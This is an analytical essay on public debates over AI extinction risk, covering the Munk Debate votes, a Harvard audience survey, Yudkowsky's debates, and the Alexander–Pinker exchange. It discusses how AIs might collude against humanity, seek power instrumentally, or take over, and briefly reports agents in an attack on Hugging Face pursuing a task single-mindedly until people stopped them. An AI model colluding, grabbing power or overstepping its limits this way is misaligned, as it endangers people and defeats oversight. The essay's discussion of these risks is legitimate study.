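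Mitchell rejected the motion more completely than LeCun did. She thought superhuman AI was too distant to take seriously as a threat, and noted that people had wrongly predicted it in the 1950s and 1960s. She called it a fallacy to imagine that a machine smarter than people would wipe out humanity because it misunderstood a request to fix climate change. She accepted that terrorists might use AI, but said that they could attack without it and that many layers of institutions and technology would stand in their way. She also argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from disinformation and bias.

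Tegmark asked Mitchell for evidence that AI was not a threat. Bengio was more persuasive when he rejected a comparison between superintelligence and an imaginary teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn. He said that nobody has evidence of such a teapot, but everyone can see that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

A commenter on von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought the advocates had missed the usual answer to Mitchell's charge that their argument was fallacious, which is that a superintelligence could understand what people wanted and still not care.

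### How the speakers talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote an analysis of the debate a few days later. He agreed with the advocates and thought AI had more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years, but he found that both sides kept changing the subject.

One confusion was over whether a danger still counts as a threat if people are expected to prevent it. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to recognise the threat to make AI safe. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. Fires rarely spread from one district to another, so an outsider can reasonably call such spread a small problem, but the fire chief has to treat it as a very serious one. The two can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether fire "poses a threat".

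The speakers also argued at length about when superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes wrote that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers predicted it would hit the Earth in 2123. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that people should worry only if superhuman AI was less than twenty years away. Bengio's remark was probably a slip, because he had told The Hub that work on the problem should start now whether the technology was three years away or thirty.

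Byrnes also noticed the debate shifting from the size of the risk to what governments should do about it. His own views show that these are separate questions, since he thought the risk was very large but weakly opposed a proposed ban on big training runs. He also objected to Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction is a distraction, because it assumes the motion is false. He argued that if the chance of extinction is above 10%, it deserves attention even if that takes some away from other causes. A reader replied that public attention is limited and that setting priorities matters. Byrnes agreed, but thought nobody could set priorities without first estimating the probability of extinction, which the debate should have addressed.

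He then looked for beliefs that, if changed, might change the speakers' minds. For LeCun, the key belief was that his unbuilt design would work safely. Byrnes expected it to produce AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. If he was right, LeCun's answer to malicious users would fail too, because there would be no well-behaved AI to defend everyone else. This disagreement matters, but it is a technical one that four speakers could hardly have settled on stage.

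Byrnes thought the main problem with Mitchell's position was overconfidence. He agreed with her that language models were a dead end, but did not see how anyone could be 99% sure that the whole field was more than thirty years from dangerous AI. Thirty years earlier, the methods behind today's systems had been an obscure specialty. He also rejected her demand for scientific evidence that may not exist in advance. He argued that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, it would be absurd to call the danger negligible just because nobody had a tested model of it. The example is a good argument against requiring tested models, but it assumes that people can already see the threat, and Mitchell's complaint was that nobody had seen comparable evidence of danger from AI.

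The motion did not specify how likely a disaster had to be to count as a threat. Tegmark said his side was arguing only that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it negligible. According to von Wendt, LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could have voted for the motion on Tegmark's reading and against it on LeCun's.

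### A swing of three points

At the start, 67% of the voters supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When asked whether they might change their minds, 92% said yes, which Griffiths called extraordinary. The voting system failed when it was time for the second vote. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, could not see a clear majority, and declared a draw for now. Ticket buyers would receive a ballot by email.

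Accounts of the result differ, but the best figure is a swing of three percentage points to the sceptics, with support for the motion falling from 67% to 64%. The organiser's results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a 3% swing and a win for the sceptics, and a notice from Munk Debates (2023) on 28 June also gives 3%. Von Wendt first saw figures of 61% to 39%, but a commenter on his post later copied an updated tally from the organiser's site, which had 64% for the motion, 36% against and a 4% gain for the sceptics. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reported 4%. Rounding could explain the difference between 3% and 4%, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points.

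The organiser has not said how many people voted, and even a small change in who voted could have produced the swing. For example, 2,000 people might have voted at the start, 1,340 for the motion and 660 against. If none of them changed their minds, but only 640 supporters and 360 opponents answered the email, the result would be 64% to 36%. In that case, 48% of supporters and 55% of opponents would have replied. Opponents could easily have been that much more likely to reply if they felt their side had done well.

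Von Wendt suggested that the difference might be random. How plausible that is depends on how many people replied. If only 200 of the 2,000 did, chance alone would move the result by at least three points in either direction about a third of the time. With 1,000 replies, a shift that large would be very unlikely unless some people had changed their minds or those who replied differed from those who did not.

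The scoring also favours the side that starts behind. Suppose all 2,000 voted twice and each side converted one in ten of the other's supporters. The advocates would lose 134 votes and gain 66, so their share would fall from 67% to 63.6%, almost exactly the reported result. The sceptics would win even though both sides had been equally persuasive.

That example also shows why the organiser was wrong to conclude that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. In it, 200 people, or 10%, change sides, but most of the changes cancel out. The total can show that one side gained more than it lost, but not how many people moved.

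Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, and he offered several explanations for the swing. He suggested LeCun may have seemed moderate beside Mitchell, and that her reminder that people have always feared new technology was easier to follow than an unfamiliar argument about an AI's goals. He also thought Bengio might have seemed more moderate, and done better, with a more extreme partner such as Yudkowsky, but the vote is poor evidence for this. On the EA Forum's copy of his post, a commenter pointed out that Tegmark, like Mitchell, had relied on a simple rule of thumb, the trend in the power of weapons.

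### The Harvard survey

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, ran a more careful poll with Soares at a public book talk there on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares gave the talk, so he co-wrote a study of his own effect on the audience, and Kestin moderated the event.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, which might help them understand human goals and values.

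Survey respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, after being told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. Of about 180 people in the audience, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

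The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Soares had the most effect on those who knew least about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
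| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the argument before and also moved up, but none of the ten self-described experts did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections, but acknowledge that two people moving down is weak evidence of a trend. Audience members also answered the familiarity question only after the event, when an hour with a specialist could have changed how much they thought they had known.

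The overall rise is unlikely to be due to luck. If people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would be very rare. But politeness could explain the rise as well as persuasion could. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Respondents' average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but an hour spent mostly on one side's case could make people more confident whether or not the case was sound.

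The estimates people gave before the talk suggest that such changes may not last. People who already knew the argument well did not start with significantly higher estimates than newcomers, though one would expect them to if hearing it once raised estimates permanently. They may have heard good objections since, or the first impression may have faded. It is also possible that the newcomers who chose to attend a talk with such an alarming title were already unusually worried.

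### Comparing the two votes

The Harvard survey's biggest advantage is that it measured change only among people who answered both times. The Munk organisers compared totals from two groups that may have differed, so they could not tell persuasion from a change in who voted. However, the 89 people in the Harvard result were only about half of the audience, and people Soares had annoyed may have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

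Kestin and Soares also asked a better question than a yes-or-no vote, which misses someone who moves from 10% to 40% and doesn't show what level of risk a "yes" implies. The instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded also reduces the confusion in Byrnes's fire example, because people who expect regulation to prevent a disaster can leave that regulation out of their estimate. But the answers are therefore not forecasts of what will happen, since a person who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still think catastrophe unlikely.

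The Munk Debate was a fairer test of the arguments. LeCun and Mitchell wanted to win, had half the speaking time and could choose their own objections. Kestin put other people's objections to Soares, who could then answer them. The two events also differed in their speakers, questions and audiences, and nearly three years of progress in AI separated them, so their results don't show that advocates persuade people only when no determined opponent is present.

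With a reliable second ballot, the Munk Debate could have measured how its audience's opinions changed that evening. Neither event could show what the public thinks, because both audiences had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. That would take national polls. The events also had no comparison group or later survey. To find out whether such evenings change minds for longer than a night, organisers could offer places by lottery to people who want to attend, then survey both winners and losers a month later.

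## One-on-one debates on podcasts and at conferences

Yudkowsky was debating his critics long before the public paid attention to AI. He debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and since ChatGPT came out he has debated a well-known hacker, a physicist, an anonymous AI director and a fellow alignment researcher. These debates provide little evidence about how many minds such events change. They are more useful for learning what the two sides disagree about, though the debaters often took hours to identify the disagreement.

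### Hanson on the speed of takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where in late 2008 they argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Dai and Crowley write in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two debated again, this time live, in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

Yudkowsky expected FOOM, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected gradual change. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares Hanson's view to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, when many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention made others possible, as when gears led to steam engines, which led to railways.

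The most revealing disagreement was over which precedent to use. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain gave one species control of the planet. Hanson preferred economic history, in which innovations come in small pieces and competitors soon copy them. Each precedent supported the view of the man who chose it, and the debate stalled because they had no agreed way to decide which one AI would resemble. The collected exchange fills more than 700 pages, and its concluding posts include Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why".

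Progress since then has looked more like Hanson's account, because several companies have improved similar systems over many years. But Yudkowsky's jump was supposed to begin once AI did most of the work of improving AI, so those years are not much of a test. Hanson returned to the argument in 2024 with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and largely shares Yudkowsky's views. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gave his own p(doom) as about 50% and Hanson's as under 1%.

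### Hotz on whether AIs would cooperate

George Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded a self-driving car company. He debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes in August 2023, with Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Hotz asked whether humanity would be dead if aliens turned up, and Yudkowsky gave unknown aliens about a 5% chance of being nice. Hotz accepted more of the case for danger than most sceptics do. He agreed that people would be in trouble if they faced intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity, but he doubted that AI would reach that level quickly.

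He gave his reasons the next day in a blog post, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023). By his estimate, all the world's machines could perform 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations a second), while all human brains together could perform 160,000. The machines would have to double their total about 16 times to catch up. He put the doubling time at four years, which implies a wait of about 65 years. If the total doubled every year, the wait would be about 16 years, so his conclusion depends heavily on an estimate he made in one line. He also compared all machines with all people, whereas Yudkowsky fears that one system, or a few working together, could outplan humanity well before machines surpass the combined computing power of human brains.

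The best part of the debate was about whether a few AI systems would work together. Hotz and Yudkowsky discussed this using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other, just as each AI laboratory gains by racing. Hotz thought superintelligent AIs would be stuck in this dilemma, in which case people might play them off against one another. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would have strong reasons to escape it and be smart enough to do so, and could then combine against humanity.

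MIRI had studied programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Hotz answered that his source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with, and that he was 99% sure such cooperation was impossible for complex systems in the real world. Readers of *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*, a set of notes on LessWrong, continued the argument. One asked how an AI could know that the code it had received was the code the other was running. Another suggested that each AI could keep its own code private and submit a short, readable program, much like a company's bylaws, to negotiate for it. That reader admitted that each side would still need some reason to expect the other to respect the result.

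On his blog, Hotz named a different crux, which was whether AIs will look like formal systems or remain "inscrutable weight matrices". The two cruxes are connected, because it is hard to prove anything about a program that nobody can read. His argument still has a gap, since people can't read one another's minds either, yet they cooperate all the time because they expect to meet again and care about their reputations. And even if AIs did constantly betray one another, the fighting might endanger people.

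Hotz said that cooperation was the whole crux, but only 84 minutes into the 90-minute debate. He and Yudkowsky had spent much of the earlier time on predictions and metaphors. According to *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz was right that timing matters but treated not knowing the date as proof that it was decades away. The same listener thought the debaters had passed over the speed of takeoff too quickly because Yudkowsky wrongly believed they agreed about it.

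### Four hours with Wolfram

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the company that makes the software Mathematica, talked with Yudkowsky for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. They discussed whether advanced AI would develop goals that conflict with human ones. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but doubted that AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed, according to the programme's description, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*.

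Wolfram is known for the idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for many programs, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. This makes it harder to predict that an AI will kill everyone, and also harder to promise that it won't. The promise matters more to anyone deciding whether to run the AI.

*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes the first hour as incredibly frustrating, because Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had written about at length in 2008. In the second hour, Wolfram began to ask relevant questions. He suggested that training might leave small, accidental quirks in a system that later lead to unwanted behaviour, which the piece recognises as a real problem in alignment. Wolfram had come close to one of Yudkowsky's main premises through his own reasoning, which most of Yudkowsky's opponents have not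 done.

They then discussed whether quirks could lead to extinction. A quirk could simply make a system break down. To be as dangerous as Yudkowsky fears, it would have to become part of a lasting goal that the system pursues competently, and Wolfram doubted that this would happen. In the chapter list for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, their discussion of changing goals and extinction comes after three and a half hours. The review *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) found the conversation much better than expected and thought the two men understood each other by the fourth hour, but couldn't recommend the whole recording.

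### The $10,000 debate

In spring 2026 an anonymous director at an AI company, known as 47F, paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky, with Shapira as host. 47F forfeited at the start, then spent much of the next 50 minutes arguing that Yudkowsky's language could lead somebody to attack AI researchers. He pressed Yudkowsky to disavow violence, and Yudkowsky did. 47F's argument was about what people should say in public and didn't address whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

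They came closest to the usual subject when 47F said that nobody can know the future, so nobody is entitled to predict extinction with confidence. Yudkowsky replied that a person who has no idea which lottery numbers will come up can still be confident that a particular ticket will lose. In the same way, he can't say what strange goal a superintelligence would have, but he thinks very few of the possible goals would leave people alive.

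This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty rules out confident predictions, but it works only if good outcomes are as rare as winning tickets. A lottery draws its numbers at random, while developers train AI on human writing and reward behaviour they like, so the odds of a good outcome might be far better. Pressing this point would have brought the debate to the question that divides Yudkowsky from critics such as MacAskill. 47F told the audience to ask their AI assistants who disagrees with Yudkowsky and why, instead of making the objections himself.

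A commenter on the newsletter defenderofthebasic thought the two men disagreed about the purpose of argument. Yudkowsky roughly believes that being wrong about reality can get people killed however clever their arguments are, so they have to be right. 47F seemed to treat argument as a contest that a clever speaker can win, and to use the payment as a pretext for trapping Yudkowsky. The commenter compared them to a scientist facing a lawyer, and admitted siding with the scientist.

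### Irving and the size of each disagreement

Geoffrey Irving was a much better-informed opponent. He has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and now has the same post at Resolution, a new non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky talked for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference for alignment researchers.

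Yudkowsky suggested that he and Irving survey their differences before discussing any in depth. Each would state a belief that the other might reject, and the other would hold a hand near the floor for slight disagreement or high for strong disagreement. The transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, includes these gestures in bracketed notes. Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that neither current human institutions nor any close to them could align a superintelligence, and Irving raised his hand high to show strong disagreement.

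Irving still thinks the problem is far from under control. He expects full superintelligence in two to three years and thinks governments should slow the race now, according to a summary of his 2026 80,000 Hours interview by its host, Reed. He thinks the methods AI companies plan to combine could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He worries most about the point at which models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good, but afterwards the models themselves will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors.

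Irving thinks alignment might succeed with present institutions and a lot of urgent research, while Yudkowsky thinks those institutions can't do it. Both would slow the race, but someone who agrees with Irving has a much stronger reason to spend the extra time on research. After the survey they discussed how Resolution's work might help, then spent the rest of the debate on scalable oversight, using AI to help people check work they can't judge alone. They couldn't settle on stage whether it would work, because nobody has yet tried these methods on a system smarter than the people overseeing it.

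### Doom Debates

Shapira has made arguments like these into a regular programme, Doom Debates, which aims to raise "mainstream awareness of imminent extinction" from AI and to build what it calls the social infrastructure for high-quality debate. The non-profit project takes donations. Its guests have included Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shapira said in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* that many guests think humanity is not doomed but disagree about why, and that those who think it is doomed also disagree about why.

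Shapira asks guests for their p(doom), and the answers vary even among people who take the danger seriously. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, said 25% (Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*). He also thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected. Craig Kaplan, who has built intelligent systems since the 1980s, said 10%, and believes that networks of AIs checking one another's work could bring the figure below 0.01%. He and Shapira argued about whether peaceful AIs could survive beside one whose goal is to conquer the universe, and they reached little consensus (Shapira, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*).

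The question gives listeners an easy way to compare guests, but they often can't tell from the number how a guest reached it. Kaplan's 10% depends on whether his networks would work as he hopes, and a listener who doubts that has little reason to adopt the figure.

On 6 June 2026 Shapira debated a whole room at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for LessWrong's readers and similar writers. He copied the format from "Surrounded", a series by the video company Jubilee in which one person faces a circle of opponents. He defended three claims for 15 minutes each:

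1. "Godlike" superintelligence is coming soon.
2. People will fail to align the first superintelligences.
3. Even if they succeed, a world with several aligned superintelligences would end in disaster.

Challengers came up one at a time. When half the audience had raised their flags, the producer called the next person. The transcript in Shapira (2026) shows how this worked for the first claim.

A challenger named Igor made the best objection. He argued that AI's abilities have grown along with its use of electricity, which has risen exponentially, so training a godlike system might take more power than the Earth has. Shapira answered that the human brain runs on only 20 watts, which shows that intelligence doesn't need so much. He expected AI to approach the brain's efficiency and then surpass it, as solar panels surpass leaves at capturing sunlight. Igor asked whether anyone had discovered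 the technology to do this soon. Shapira pointed to the trend in how much intelligence developers get from each unit of power. Igor said he didn't expect it before 2032, and Shapira replied that 2032 was soon.

The brain is good evidence that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but it gives almost no indication of how quickly engineers will build it, which was the point in dispute. The trend is more relevant, but as Igor said, neither man had figures for it. Igor had also suggested that intelligence may have a ceiling and that humans may already be close to it, like a ball that is nearly as smooth as polishing can make it. Shapira responded to the point about power, and the flags went up before he had answered the one about a ceiling.

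The next challenger, Federico, lasted about two minutes. He asked whether warnings like Shapira's might lead researchers to put more work into safety, which would slow AI down. Shapira replied that humanity is "generally insane". Federico's idea deserved more time, since three concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had lowered their estimates for a similar reason.

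A third challenger asked what "soon" and "godlike" meant. Shapira said that soon meant within ten years, but that he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". He defined godlike as being as astonishing to people today as the civilisation of 2046 would be to somebody from the year zero. The challenger thought this couldn't happen within ten years because enough infrastructure would be too hard to build, but was unsure about twenty. The claim was by that point in the debate much easier to defend than it had first sounded, and many sceptics could have accepted it.

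### What each format rewards

The flags at LessOnline reward speed. A challenger has to make a point in a minute or two, before the audience gets bored, and the host needs only a reply that sounds good enough until the flags go up. The format lets the audience hear many objections but tests none of them well. A podcast debate of an hour or two leaves more time but still favours whoever has a ready answer. Hotz struggled when the conversation turned to cooperation between AIs, which he hadn't had a chance to think through beforehand.

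Shapira noticed the same thing about himself. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he says he spent five hours reviewing his two-hour debate with Hanson and found significantly better counterarguments than those he had made live. He thought he listened about twice as well when he could pause the recording. He still believed the live debate had exposed their main disagreement. But anyone who heard only the live debate would have judged Hanson's case against weaker replies than Shapira could give.

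Wolfram's four-hour conversation was worth persisting with, because long conversations give an intelligent outsider time to get past questions that his opponent answered years ago. But few people who aren't already interested will stay to the end. The 2008 posts gave Hanson and Yudkowsky time to think and left a record that others could check. Even so, they could each write thousands of words without agreeing on what they were arguing about.

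In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Miessler (2023) complained that 90% of such discussions is heat instead of light. He wanted debaters to find a disagreement, state their positions, listen to the rebuttal and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on. Yudkowsky and Irving came closest to this. Raising a hand takes a second, makes the speaker's belief clear, and stops two people from spending an hour on something they both accept. But it requires opponents who want to find out where they differ, so 47F would have had little use for it.

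Hotz raised challenges while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position. A challenger can drop an objection that fails and try another, but the defender has to answer them all. Listeners therefore learn much more about whether Yudkowsky's view survives criticism than about whether his opponent's does. For example, Hotz expected slow growth and constant betrayal between AIs, but he never had to show that these would make the world safe for people. Debaters could correct this by switching roles halfway through.

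### Manner, dress and the case for continuing

Yudkowsky wore a steampunk costume, in the style of Victorian science fiction, to the debate with 47F. About a week later, Shapira and his producer went through viewers' reactions on a livestream. One section of Shapira (2026) is titled "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", after a YouTube comment. The commenter on defenderofthebasic called Yudkowsky's clothes a "crazy getup", but also thought they were in character and served as "a cult-repelling outfit", presumably because it is harder to revere a man dressed like that. This may work on people who already know him, but people who have never heard of him see a stranger in costume predicting that everyone will die, and many will stop listening before the lottery ticket comes up.

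Other complaints concern how he explains things. A reader of *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* asked why someone so good at explaining wasn't doing a better job with claims he found obvious. After another interview in 2023, a supporter had suggested that he get help with public relations, because officials and the general public have different norms from his usual readers. These critics mostly wanted him to be more persuasive, and his presentation doesn't determine whether he is right. But first impressions matter for advocates who go on podcasts to win over the public.

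MIRI (2025) noted after the Wolfram debate that Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. He also thinks the word "doom" is harmful, so Shapira left his programme's name off the debate with 47F and presented it as an event on his channel. Shapira accepted the objection but said he hadn't found another short name for people who fear extinction.

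Shapira's producer said the debate with 47F had gone "seriously viral" when it had about 15,000 views on YouTube, compared with millions for interviews about Yudkowsky's book. The audiences at LessOnline and ILIAD III were mostly people who already follow the subject. The listener who enjoyed the Wolfram debate already believed that AI would kill everyone, and hoped the conversation would strengthen that intuition. Debates before such audiences can improve the arguments but can't bring many new people to the cause.

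These debates don't always help the advocate, either. One LessWrong reader who had expected human-level AI within one to three years moved the estimate closer to ten after listening to Hotz. This is only one person, but it shows the risk of giving a sceptic an hour and a half to make his case. Alexander thinks in-person debates are bad for seeking the truth. He said so in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), addressed to the psychologist, whom he had challenged to one.

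The best reason to keep holding these debates is that a sceptical listener can hear an objection from someone who believes it, then judge the answer. A book or a talk can't offer this, because its author chooses which objections to include. A host who knows the subject also helps. Kaplan called his episode of Doom Debates one of his best podcast appearances because Shapira, the host, had pushed back. Shapira has also discussed awkward subjects carefully on the programme, including whether Yudkowsky's TIME article called for violence.

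The choice of opponent matters more than the number of debates. Wolfram and Irving both advanced the discussion because they wanted to understand the argument and had thought hard about related problems. 47F paid for his debate. Shapira later joked on his live call-in show that anyone could have an episode for $10,000, and that he and his producer might raise the money themselves to bring Yudkowsky back. Yudkowsky has said he is willing to debate somebody else. If he wants to persuade people outside the movement, he would do better to debate a serious critic who can explain why training might produce a safe system, and to agree with that critic on a list of disagreements beforehand.

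## The written exchange between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, with an audience vote and money at stake. Alexander had never debated in public before. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist best known for books arguing that violence has declined and human life has improved, had dismissed fears of murderous AI for more than a decade. Frustrated by Pinker's recent social media posts, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had spent enough time calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against somebody who would push back.

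Pinker declined six days later in the online magazine Quillette. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he explained why he dislikes such contests and why he thinks people exaggerate the danger. Alexander answered on his blog on 6 October. On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer essay in Quillette, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

Aaronson and Pinker had already disagreed in June 2022 about whether language models would keep improving as they grew, in an exchange Aaronson published as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. They continued it in July, in a round that New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) discusses. Aaronson wrote that Pinker and his allies were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

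### The case against live debate

Pinker compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated subject to two sides, reward the best put-down and turn a search for truth into a struggle for dominance, and that the result depends heavily on who happens to be in the audience.

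Pinker had taken part in only one debate with an audience vote, a 2015 Munk Debate on whether humanity's best days lie ahead. Malcolm Gladwell, on the other side, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker thought nobody had found the evening edifying, and his complaint is more convincing because his side won. The 2023 Munk Debate on AI also supports his complaint, since its motion didn't specify how likely a disaster had to be, and its result may have depended on who answered an email.

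Pinker also objected to the wager. He likes bets as a test of belief, but thinks people should bet on predictions that can be checked against events, whereas a vote shows only which speaker the audience found more convincing.

Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one for a different reason. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable". He joked that California law ruled out a duel, so he wanted to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Questioning someone in person does have an advantage, because a speaker who skips an awkward question on stage usually looks evasive, while most readers don't notice when a writer skips one. Pinker's objections apply much more to the vote and the showmanship than to the questioning, so an interview with a strict moderator and no vote would have avoided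 most of them.

Podcasters and debating societies sent Alexander many offers to host a debate before Pinker had replied. After Pinker declined, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (Shapira) still devoted a segment to whether he was obliged to debate.

### Intelligence as a quantity

Pinker believes that predictions of doom rest on an underdeveloped idea of intelligence, as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people to smart people and can be extrapolated to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however well it reasons, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

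Alexander replied that his argument doesn't require anything so grand. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so at today's abilities or just below human level.

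Alexander then defended the idea that intelligence is partly a single ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, which Pinker has written about. Alexander cited studies that found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. He saw the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

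In the 2022 exchange, Pinker had called *g* a real statistical pattern that doesn't explain how a mind works, just as horsepower is a useful measure that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison helps Alexander, because people can expect the car with more horsepower to win a race without understanding its engine, but it also helps Pinker, because no amount of horsepower will make a car fly. The writer Richard Hanania raised a related doubt in an earlier email exchange with Pinker, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* (Hanania), suggesting that people who have defended *g* against silly objections may be too ready to imagine a single scale that covers different species and machines.

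The pattern in AI models also has a simpler explanation. Each generation has had more data, more computing power and more training on more kinds of task, so its abilities could rise together without sharing a common cause. Alexander's answer to Pinker is a good one even if this explanation is right, because his case requires only that AI become better than people at the skills that would matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific research, whether or not those improvements share a cause.

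But the comparison of GPT models does not address Pinker's remark about experiments. If a superintelligence has to test its ideas in the physical world, it can't design a perfect virus by reasoning alone. Experiments take time and equipment, and people might notice them. The need for experiments is a serious problem for any story in which AI becomes unstoppable in days, but a smaller one for "AI 2027", in which people cooperate with the AI for years and let it cure diseases and run much of the economy before it turns on them.

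### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker singled out the paperclip maximiser as preposterous. This imaginary AI uses up everything, including human bodies, to produce the paperclips its makers want. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

Pinker had made this argument at greater length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that being clever is different from wanting something. In his view, humans are often both clever and domineering because natural selection is a competition, but engineers design AI, and they have no reason to make it ambitious. LeCun later told Fridman much the same.

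Pinker and the alignment advocates agree more than either side tends to admit. Both think that intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker validly concludes from this that a superintelligence would not automatically be cruel, and the advocates, just as validly, that it would not automatically be kind. They disagree about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek power as a means to many different goals, even if it didn't value power for itself.

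Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* had already complained about this in 2022. They quoted Pinker's mockery of the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". One admirer of his books was saddened that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

An objection to AI with a lust for power does not apply to an AI that takes control of things because they are useful. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this distinction matters. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (Singal), called the attack a clear, much lower-stakes example of the paperclip problem. The agents pursued their task single-mindedly, and their behavior can be explained without supposing that they enjoyed power. Pinker can reasonably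 doubt that anything similar could kill everyone, because the agents were far weaker than a superintelligence and people stopped them.

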